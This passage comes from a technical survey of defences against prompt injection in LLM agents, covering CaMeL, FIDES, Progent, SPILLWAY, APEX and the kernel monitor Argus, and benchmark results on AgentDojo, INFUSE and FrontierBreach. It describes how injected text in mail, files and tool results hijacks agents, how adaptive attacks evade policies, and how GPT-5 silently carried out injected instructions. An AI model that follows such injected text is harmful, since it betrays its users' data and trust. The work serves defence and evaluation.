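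Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model ranks programs and data by how far they can be trusted. A program that reads less trusted data drops to the level of that data, and no program may change anything at a level above its own. David C passes on a rule with the same logic, that a model's privileges should be lowered while it handles a stranger's text. In Biba's terms, the mail assistant can regain its authority only through a trusted channel, such as the user's approval.

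*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) sets out the principle that after an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

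A rough way to apply least privilege is to check which abilities an agent combines. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. With all three, an attacker can make the agent steal the data. The mail assistant has all three if it can send mail, since its mailbox holds both private messages and text from strangers.

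An injected instruction can't steal private data if the agent has no access to that data, no exposure to untrusted content, or no way to send data out. But ways to send data out can be hard to spot. In EchoLeak, the stolen data left in the address of an image.

The trifecta covers only data theft, but an injection can also make an agent delete files or spend money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from October 2025, covers these cases too. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a job needs all three, the agent should run under human supervision or some other reliable check. Willison (2025) says in *New prompt injection papers* that the rule draws on both the trifecta and an earlier rule from Google's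 Chrome team.

Both rules are easy to apply before anyone builds the agent, but they are crude. The Rule of Two permits an agent that reads strangers' text and can change things, as long as it can't reach anything sensitive, yet such an agent could still post spam under its user's name. And many jobs people want an office assistant to do need all three properties, so protection then depends on the supervision.

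### Asking the user

The usual form of supervision is a confirmation request. Before the mail assistant sends the summary, its software shows the user the recipient's address and waits for approval. A user who reads the address would probably notice that it belongs to a stranger.

Users who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), and add that an attacker can try to deceive the person approving. Even an attentive user may lack the facts to judge a request if the agent's explanation repeats forged records, as it did in the tests of agent data injection.

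Some products now require the user's approval less often. In 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in its coding agent Claude Code for customers on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Willison notes in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*. Auto mode lets the agent take many steps without waiting for the user.

Confirmation therefore works best when requests are rare and show the actual values in the tool call. The defences in the rest of this section use rules to decide most cases, and several require user confirmation only for the others.

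### Separating the planner from the reader

An agent that reads a stranger's message and then chooses its next step breaks Biba's rule by design. Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (April 2023) proposed dividing the work between a planning model that can call tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes material between them by name, so the planning model might order a summary to be displayed without seeing its text.

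The stranger's message now reaches only the quarantined model, which can't act on it. But that model still supplies values that the plan uses. If the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in a meeting, the quarantined model has to find the document's name, and perhaps Bob's address, in the meeting notes. Injected text in the notes could change either one, so the assistant could send the wrong document or send it to the wrong person, even though the plan stays the same.

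In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, which Willison welcomed partly because it addresses this flaw in the earlier pattern. Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to summarise the new messages and send the summary to Anna, at the address she gives in one of them. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request and the list of tools. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language: fetch the messages, summarise them, find Anna's address, send the summary there.
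2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When it fetches the messages, it records where each one came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages, writes the summary and picks out an address. The stranger's text may mislead it into picking the wrong one, but it can't add a line to the program.
4. The interpreter attaches the origins of the messages to both results. The address now carries a record that it came from incoming mail.
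5. Before the sending tool runs, the interpreter checks the call against a policy. If the policy accepts only addresses from the user or the user's contacts, the interpreter blocks the call or, as TechSpot explains, asks the user to confirm it.

If the user only wants to read the summary, the program has no line that sends mail, so the stranger's request can't make it send any. The stranger could still spoil the summary, for instance by getting the quarantined model to leave something out.

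CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. The drop in completed tasks was modest here, but it was far larger when Choi and colleagues tested the strict version.

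CaMeL is also hard to add to an existing product. The agent has to write whole programs instead of making ordinary tool calls, so a developer must rebuild the software around the model.

### Trust and secrecy labels in FIDES

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built an agent called FIDES that keeps the normal loop of tool calls and results. It relies on information-flow control, the approach that the SAMOS gateway and Microsoft's GitHub labels also use. Every piece of data carries a trust label and a list of people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces *x* and *y*, the labels combine as well:

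trust(*x* + *y*) = trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted

readers(*x* + *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Before each tool call, a fixed program applies two policies. The first allows a call with serious consequences only if trusted data alone led to it. The second allows each piece of information to go only to people on its list of readers. The second policy can't stop an injection from causing a call, but it limits who can receive private data.

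In an ordinary agent, a single message from a stranger would make the whole context untrusted, and these policies would then let the agent do little. To avoid this, FIDES takes any part of a tool result that would lower the context's label, stores it in a variable, and shows the planning model only the variable's name. Trusted parts, such as a date generated by the mail system, stay visible.

How much the planning model has to learn depends on the job:

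| The user's request | What the planning model must learn | How FIDES can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Send the three latest emails to a colleague | Nothing | It passes the variable straight to the messaging tool |
| Send a summary of them | Nothing | A quarantined model writes the summary into a new variable |
| Add a meeting to the calendar if one of them asks for it | Whether any of them asks | The quarantined model may answer only yes or no, and the planning model sees the answer |

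The yes-or-no answer in the last row breaks the strict rule, because untrusted text influences what the agent does next. But the answer carries only one bit of information. A stranger can cause an unwanted calendar entry or prevent a wanted one, but can't send the agent an instruction. FIDES records the type of each answer in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would reject a sentence.

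Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, leaving out the yes-or-no restriction because few of the tasks needed it. After removing misjudged cases by hand, they counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent. Hiding data reduced this to 21, and also adding the policy checks reduced it to zero. The next table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

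| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (team chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data lets the agent complete some of the tasks that the checks would otherwise block, except in the travel tasks, where GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. A better planner can't recover all the blocked tasks, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

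The perfect security score is also partly due to how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. The result shows that the checks enforce the labels correctly, but a company labelling its own data wouldn't have a list of future attacks to work from.

### Rules for each tool call in Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that needs no labels on data. It sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on the values in the call, such as a particular recipient. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the software blocks any call that no rule covers. After blocking a call, it sends an error message so that the agent can carry on with the rest of the job.

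Nobody could write such a list by hand for every request, so a language model drafts it from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. That model may read hostile text while doing so. To limit the danger, Progent compares the calls that the current policy *P* allows, written A(*P*), with those that the proposed policy *P*′ allows. It applies the change automatically only if

A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*)

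which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can ever hold together, settles this for all possible values. Any change that would allow something new needs approval.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in Alice's email. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The tasks are to summarise recent messages and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. Reading mail and posting to Slack require new permissions, which need approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to that one recipient without further approval. One of the recent messages contains an injected request for the whole inbox. If this leads the model to propose permission to send email, the solver flags another expansion of the policy,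 which the user can refuse.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the author of the policies, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent remained about as useful as before. On ASB, another set of simulated tasks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the software approved every expansion of the policy to imitate a careless user, so the AgentDojo result doesn't depend on anyone refusing a bad request. Most of the reduction on AgentDojo came from the initial policy, which GPT-4o drafted before the agent had read anything untrusted. Without any later updates, the rate was 2.5%. It fell to zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion. Only 6% of the updates needed a user's approval.

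*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write, and that a hostile tool result may cause an update that loosens the rules. The solver partly addresses the second objection by detecting every loosening, but it cannot distinguish a legitimate request for more permission from a malicious one, so the approver has to do that.

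In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues published a small independent test of Progent. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds its own tools on the same approach. They used a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the policies. The test covered eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments, and they ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, to try to get the policy-writing model to permit it.

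| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, probably because its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. That makes it a weak test of Progent. The researchers didn't try an attack optimised by a program, or one that used only tools the policy already allowed. Under the standard attack, the defence also cut the share of tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task.

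### Checking the destination

Much of that overhead comes from asking a model to interpret each task. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) avoids most of it by checking mainly the destination of each action. A mail tool returns the sender's address in a field reserved for addresses, while a stranger's injected text usually sits in a free-text field such as the body. SPILLWAY collects addresses, account numbers and similar identifiers from the reserved fields before the tool result is turned into text for the model.

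When the agent proposes to send something or make a payment, SPILLWAY looks up the destination. It accepts the destination only if the user named it, or if a tool returned it in a reserved field and it doesn't also appear in free text. If the body of a stranger's message asks the agent to send a summary to an outside address, SPILLWAY rejects the address. Forging a sender line in the body shouldn't help the attacker either, because the software reads the real sender field.

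A strict lookup would also refuse legitimate work, such as sending a report to an address in the meeting notes. Fixed rules allow some of these cases. For others, a local language model judges whether the user's task implies the recipient and the content. SPILLWAY also deletes text that looks like an injection before the agent reads it, and it never lets the model approve a destination found in the deleted text. In one test without this safeguard, the model approved a payment to the attacker's account when the user asked the agent to pay a bill.

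Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY with three models in AgentDojo's four environments. No standard injection succeeded in any of the 12 combinations, compared with an average of 30.5% without a defence. The agents completed 52.2% of ordinary tasks, down from 54.0%, and SPILLWAY added less than one model call and less than half a second per task. Some of its deletion rules match the standard injection's exact format, which would make this test easier to pass. But the researchers also tested one of the models with the destination check and without the deletion rules or the judge, and again no attack succeeded.

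They also replayed injections from an attacker that another team had trained by reinforcement learning, and 0.6% succeeded. That attacker didn't adjust to SPILLWAY.

The lookup alone wouldn't stop the assistant from emailing the summary back to a stranger who wrote the message, because the stranger's address is in the sender field and so counts as a known destination. Lim and colleagues tried 126 cases in which the attacker was the sender. Only one attack worked on the undefended agent, so although SPILLWAY blocked it, the test provides little evidence about this risk.

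### A contract before the agent reads anything

*APEX* (2026) also checks actions just before the agent affects the outside world or releases an answer, and its checks cover more than the destination. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, a language model turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and where each value in them must come from. For a request to pay the cheapest supplier, the contract might require that the account number belong to the supplier with the lowest price in a particular list.

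When the agent proposes an action, APEX works backwards through the contract, using the records of earlier tool calls to reconstruct what each value should be. If it can't reproduce the proposed account number, it rejects the payment. The contract stays fixed, so nothing in the supplier list can add a permission.

APEX also sets traps by replacing some details in untrusted text with unique codes. It chooses details that the task doesn't need, so an agent doing its job properly has no reason to use the codes. If one appears as the recipient of an email, the agent must have taken the address from text that should not have influenced its choice. APEX then stops the action and can pass the remaining work to a fresh agent that hasn't read the injection.

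With APEX, no attack succeeded in five of six sets of tests, and 0.56% succeeded in the sixth. The tests covered ordinary tools, MCP servers and skills, which are packages of instructions and helper programs for agents. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 86.6% of ordinary tasks with APEX and 88.7% without it. Removing the contract check from APEX let 57.6% of attacks through on ASB, and removing the traps let 6.5% through on a set of poisoned MCP tools.

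They then used three existing attack tools that refine or disguise injections. APEX still stopped every attack. On the part of ASB where they could use one of these attack tools, attacks on CaMeL succeeded 26.3% of the time, up from 10.8% with the original injections. CaMeL enforces its policies exactly, but it stops only what those policies forbid, and the agent had different tools here from those CaMeL's developers had used.

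APEX still relies on a language model's judgement in two steps. The model has to understand the request correctly when it writes the contract, which an attacker can't influence. It also has to choose when several values could satisfy a condition, and an attacker might influence that choice.

### Checks in the operating system

A coding agent can run shell commands, and one command may start other programs that never pass through a tool-call check. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar et al., 2026) addresses this with Argus, a reference monitor in the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and every program has to go through it to open a file or a network connection. An administrator can attach Argus to a running agent without changing the agent's code.

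In the researchers' example, a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and a file in the project contains injected text that asks for a cloud password. Argus would respond as follows:

1. It captures what the user typed and derives a list of rights from it, such as reading and changing files in the project folder. Text that the agent reads later can't add to the list.
2. The agent reads the test and edits the code. Both actions fall within its rights, so the kernel lets them through immediately.
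3. One of the agent's commands reads the password file. Argus marks that process as having touched a secret, and the mark spreads to any process or file that receives data from it.
4. A second command tries to upload the data. Argus pauses it before anything leaves the computer and finds that the user never named the destination.
5. A separate language model judges the cases that fixed rules can't settle. Here it finds that the upload doesn't fit the task, and Argus ends that command. The agent sees that the command failed and goes on fixing the test.

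Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus in 126 attack scenarios with real shell commands. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once.

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | With Argus | Tasks completed without Argus | With Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 100.0% | 98.4% |
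| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 98.4% | 97.6% |

On average, 74.1% of the attacks failed with Argus in place, though the models resisted about 45% without any help. Argus did best against attacks that ran commands or stole passwords, because these look unusual from inside the kernel. It did much worse when the attack used the same file reads and web requests as the real task. For three of the four models, it stopped only 20% to 47% of the attacks hidden in files, search results and web pages. It also raised false alarms in 27.9% of GLM-5.2's harmless runs, though the agent usually recovered.

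In the same scenarios with GPT-5.1, CaMeL stopped 54.8% of attacks and completed 77.0% of tasks, while Argus stopped 61.1% and completed 98.2%. In 15 of the scenarios, the hostile instruction is part of the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design.

Argus would do little to protect the mail assistant. The kernel decides whether to allow a connection based on its destination, not the message inside, and the assistant needs to connect to the user's mail provider to do its job. The kernel therefore couldn't distinguish an email to the stranger from any other email.

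### Wrong labels and indirect leaks

A monitor that works perfectly can still enforce the wrong policy. Most of these defences treat whatever the user types as trusted. If a stranger persuades the user to paste text into the request, CaMeL's planning model will read it as part of the task. Narisetty and colleagues also note that in the released version of FIDES, data counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. They consider the initial labels the least developed part of the approach, since someone has to decide who could have written the text in each field, header and connected agent.

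Labels also miss information that leaks through a side channel, an indirect sign such as whether or when an action happens. Suppose an agent opens a public web page only if a private message mentions a merger. The agent sends the page's owner nothing private, but the owner can infer from the visit that the message mentions a merger. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind in their system, one of which used an error caused by the attacker. FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks either. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter rule but rejected it as impractical, because an agent that had read anything secret could then hardly use any tool with publicly visible effects.

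### Harm within permitted actions

An attacker who can't get a forbidden action past the monitor may use a permitted one instead. If the user asks the assistant to reply to a customer, the monitor can confirm the recipient but not whether the reply is accurate. Argus doesn't cover cases where an agent writes false content into a file the user asked it to edit, and Progent doesn't cover those where an attacker persuades an agent to prefer one product among several acceptable ones. The same weakness explains why Progent did so little against task tampering in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

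None of these systems reliably protects the wording of an answer. A poisoned document can still lead the agent to write a misleading summary, and the user may act on it. CaMeL's developers explicitly left this problem out of their design.

### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

The strongest guarantees apply when the user's request alone determines the plan. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent must see the data before choosing its actions. Only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks were of this kind, compared with 43.8% in banking and 42.9% in Slack.

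For some of these tasks, it's enough to let the untrusted text determine which action the agent takes from a short, fixed list. An email could determine whether the assistant schedules a meeting, forwards the message or sends an out-of-office reply, but it couldn't add a fourth action. This works only if the developer or the planning model can list the actions in advance.

A request to carry out the to-do list in an email gives the agent no fixed set of actions to choose from. APEX can't fully express such a request in a contract, and its developers suggest that the user limit who may give instructions and which actions those people may authorise. Progent can ask for approval as each new permission comes up, and CaMeL can ask the user to confirm an action. All three leave the decision to a person, who may by then be approving requests out of habit. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks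 the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has worked out in general which of them an agent can do safely.

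## How well the defences hold when measured

A test of a defence has to measure how much work the agent still finishes as well as how many attacks fail. An agent that refused every job it couldn't plan in advance would be safe from malicious to-do lists, but it couldn't carry out legitimate ones either.

### What a sound test reports

Suppose a tester wants to evaluate a new filter for the mail assistant. The tester gives the assistant 100 jobs with ordinary mail, then the same jobs with an injection in one of the messages, and runs both sets again without the filter. The results should include:

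- the attack success rate with and without the filter
- the share of jobs completed under attack, because an assistant that notices an injection and stops has protected its user but hasn't written the summary
- the share completed when nobody is attacking, which is the normal situation
- false refusals, in which the assistant declines a harmless job or the filter blocks a harmless message
- the added delay and cost, usually in seconds and tokens per job

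Models with similar safety scores can respond to injected text in very different ways. The security company Reco gave Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 nearly identical safety scores. When Opus 4.8 noticed injected text, it usually explained the problem and declined. Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8, so its user would often have received nothing and not known why.

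Readers also need to know how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker knew about the defence, and who or what judged whether an attack had succeeded.

### AgentDojo, the common yardstick

Most developers of defences test them on AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. Each of its four simulated environments has its own tools and invented data. The original version has 97 user tasks. Pairing them with a set of attacker's goals gives 629 security tests, which work as follows:

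1. The software places injected text somewhere in the data that the agent will read while doing the user's task.
2. The agent works through the task by calling the simulated tools, which change the simulated mailbox, bank account or calendar.
3. One short program checks whether the agent completed the user's task. Another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

The two checks are independent, so AgentDojo can distinguish an agent that ignored the attack and finished the task from one that gave up. Ordinary code does the checking, so the result doesn't depend on an AI judge. Researchers can also add their own attacks and defences.

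However, AgentDojo's tasks are easier to protect than many real jobs. In their survey, Wang and colleagues criticise AgentDojo and other benchmarks for relying mostly on fully specified tasks. AgentDojo's agents also use narrow tools, such as functions for sending email or paying a bill, whereas a coding agent can type any command into a shell.

AgentDojo's standard attacks are also out of date. They hardly ever worked on the undefended GPT-5.2 agent that Choi and colleagues tested, so adding a defence could barely lower the success rate. Researchers can substitute stronger attacks, and 14 of the 37 attack papers in the survey use automated search to find effective wording, but most tests of defences still use handwritten templates. Wang and colleagues warn that this creates a false sense of security, and the results of Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks support their warning.

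Even results from the same benchmark may not be comparable. CommandSans reports an attack success rate of 34.7% on AgentDojo for GPT-4o with no defence, while Progent reports 39.9%. Research teams choose their own attack wording, tasks and software versions, so a defence's result means little without the undefended rate from the same test.

### Longer jobs in INFUSE

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark for agents that work in a shell. Its 40 tasks include debugging programs, organising files and deploying software, and some take many steps. The 56 attack scenarios have five types of goal: stealing data, altering data, gaining extra privileges, disabling safeguards, and slipping untrusted software into a project. The injected text can be in a file's name or contents, a configuration file, an archive or the output of a command.

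The researchers collected 41,824 runs under attack with 19 models, 26,220 of them without any defence. For each run, GPT-4o-mini read the record and judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions, and automatic checks looked for concrete evidence such as a stolen file or a changed password. The table shows results without a defence for some of the models. The last two columns use GPT-4o-mini's verdicts.

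| Model | Attacks that succeeded (AI judge) | Attacks that succeeded (automatic checks) | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% | 36.2% | 92.5% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 77.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 16.2% | 17.5% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7% | 18.4% | 67.5% | 63.1% |
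| Gemma 3 27B | 13.8% | 9.8% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| Average of all models tested | 19.6% | 15.4% | 63.2% | 51.3% |

Many of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs hit a spending limit and stopped early, which is the only reason it looks the safest. The automatic checks still found more than three times as many successful attacks as the judge did. The judge's verdicts agreed only moderately with people's, and it tended to miss successful attacks, so the true average may be somewhat higher than 19.6%.

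The judge also overcounted completed tasks when there was no attack. It marked 63.2% of tasks as complete, but only 35.8% passed the tasks' own test programs.

More capable models were not consistently safer, and neither were larger ones. GPT-5 completed far more tasks than GPT-5-Nano, but attacks on it succeeded three times as often. GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a step the job required, carried it out, and then finished the user's task, so a user who checked only the finished work would have had no reason to suspect an attack. The larger model resisted attacks better in the Llama and Gemma families but worse in the Qwen family.

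Across models, attack success correlated only weakly with scores on a general knowledge test (−0.28, where 0 means no relationship). Models that normally took more steps tended to be more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.50. But for any one model, longer runs were no more likely to go wrong than shorter ones, which counts against the explanation that reading more text gives an attacker more chances.

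Attack success also varied with the type of work. In one set of 20 attacks on 14 models, the success rate was 51.6% during a technical writing task, 49.9% during a file-organising task, and 49.1% and 36.5% during two security tasks. The models therefore didn't reliably become more careful when the job was about security. No model refused outright in more than 1% of runs.

### What INFUSE found about defences

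Nguyen and colleagues tried five defences on five models, using 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents had been especially vulnerable.

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Explicit instructions not to follow injected text | 14.3% |
| Tags that name the source of each piece of text | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing the text before the agent reads it | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard, a safety classifier | 43.8% |
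| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 44.0% |

The written instructions did best, although a similar warning had barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo in Microsoft's tests of spotlighting. Newer models may follow such warnings better, but the two tests also used different attacks and tasks. The attacks in this test were fixed in advance, whereas Nasr and colleagues defeated defences of this type by rewriting the injections to overcome them.

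The two classifiers did poorly, probably because their developers designed them to spot harmful conversations. A request to edit a configuration file doesn't look harmful, even when it opens the computer to an intruder. Paraphrasing made GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 14B slightly more vulnerable, perhaps because a clear paraphrase of an injected instruction is still an instruction.

The effect on ordinary usefulness varied widely between models. With the written instructions, the share of tasks completed rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. A warning that works well with one model may therefore not suit another.

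The researchers also tested how much the results depended on the program around the model. Their earlier tests used a simple agent that can only run shell commands. They took 456 combinations of model, task and attack in which the attack had succeeded against that agent, and replayed them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. The attack succeeded again in only 102 of them, or 22.4%. Some of that drop would probably have appeared if they had rerun the simple agent, since the same attack doesn't always succeed on every run.

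The order of the models also changed. Of the attacks replayed in Claude Code, 28.0% succeeded again with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 18.9% with GPT-4o-mini, although Haiku had been much safer in the simple agent. Only 25 of the replays used Haiku, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, the success rates in INFUSE apply to a model inside one particular program and may not hold for the product a customer buys.

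### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Wang and colleagues published AgentPI in February 2026 to fill a gap they saw in AgentDojo and similar tests. All five of its task types require the agent to act on something it finds along the way, and the attacks target the agent's decision about how to act.

The researchers tested eight defences and recorded the attack success rate, the tasks completed, and the time and tokens used. None combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay. They define trustworthiness as security and explainability, the ability to show why the defence allowed or blocked something.

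Text filters were fast, but more sophisticated injections got past them. Defences that checked the agent's actions enforced clearer limits, but some cost up to three times as much to run as the agent alone. Others kept the agent safe by refusing early, which made it unusable for complex jobs. Having a second language model judge each action makes the decisions hard to explain, and having a person do it adds delay.

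Wang and colleagues call this a trilemma, but their finding covers eight defences and doesn't prove that no defence could do better. SPILLWAY, for example, is fast and relies mostly on fixed rules, though its developers tested it on AgentDojo, where far fewer tasks depend on what the agent reads.

### One attempt or a hundred

In late 2025, testers hijacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with up to ten and 63.0% with up to a hundred.

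If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 4.7%, this gives about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The actual results were lower, and far lower after a hundred attempts.

The likely explanation is that 4.7% is an average over scenarios that differ greatly. Suppose attackers could never succeed in 37% of the scenarios and had a 7.5% chance per attempt in each of the others. A single attempt would succeed about 4.7% of the time on average (63% of 7.5%). Further attempts would add successes only in the vulnerable scenarios, so attackers could never succeed in more than 63% of all scenarios.

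| Attempts | Measured | Same chance in every scenario | 37% of scenarios immune, 7.5% chance in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

This split fits the measurements closely, but three measurements are too few to confirm it. The chances probably vary more gradually, and some scenarios that survived a hundred attempts might fail after a thousand. The total may also have stayed low because the attempts were too similar, since a model that resists one version of a trick will probably resist the others.

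In either case, the average is a poor guide to any particular user's risk. A persistent attacker will almost certainly get through if a company's agent does work like that in the vulnerable scenarios, while an agent that does the other kind of work may be fairly safe. Developers could publish results for each scenario so that customers can tell which group they are in.

Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 show that the success of an attack can depend heavily on the channel. According to VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts and without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An overall average would depend mostly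 on how many tests of each type it included.

Later models did much better under repeated attack. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of tests on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that a single attack attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with about 18% for Opus 4.6. After a hundred attempts, the success rate against Mythos Preview was still near zero. The security company Gray Swan ran these tests with the UK AI Security Institute, using 19 scenarios.

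### What developers report about recent models

Anthropic's July 2026 attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 are among the lowest any developer has reported. The Decoder, drawing on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a general test by Gray Swan that allowed 15 attempts, the rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8.

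Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios doesn't mean the risk is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of real browsing, with one attempt in each, a model with a true attack success rate of 2.3% would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all. But they aren't a random sample, because real attackers look for whatever the testers missed.

Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that adaptive attacks in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic released a newer version of Fable 5, Fable 5.2, in November, so Fable 5's scores may not apply to the current model.

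OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. In October the company published results for GPT-6 Sol, a model in the same generation. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports robustness scores of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If those scores are the share of attacks resisted, about 2.9% of the indirect attacks got through. These results predate GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November.

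### An outside test of the newest models

The security company PromptArmor, which shares its name with a filter that researchers have tested, tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and two Gemini 4 models against the same attacks. Its *FrontierBreach* test gives the models long office jobs, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The company adds attacks to these jobs, modelled on ones its researchers have found in real systems, with goals that include stealing data and installing ransomware.

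| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The margins of error for neighbouring models overlap, so the order at the top is uncertain. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is much too large to be chance, and it supports OpenAI's description of the newer model. Even so, every model in the table sometimes followed the attacker's instructions.

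These results qualify INFUSE's finding that more capable models are no safer. The newest models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all among the safest, probably because those companies now train against injections. But newer models weren't always safer. Attacks succeeded 31.4% of the time against Kimi K3 and 50.0% against the later Kimi K3.1 Pro.

PromptArmor sells security services and advertises that the attacks in its FrontierBreach benchmark succeed more often against leading models than those in any other benchmark. That makes FrontierBreach useful for finding weaknesses, but its rates don't estimate how often attacks will succeed against an ordinary user's agent. The company also ran all the models at medium effort, and a different setting might change the results.

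Independent attackers have had similar success against a wide range of models. In a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues described in March 2026, participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Nguyen and colleagues report that the participants found more than 8,000 successful attacks, including at least one against every model.

### Why the scores can't be ranked together

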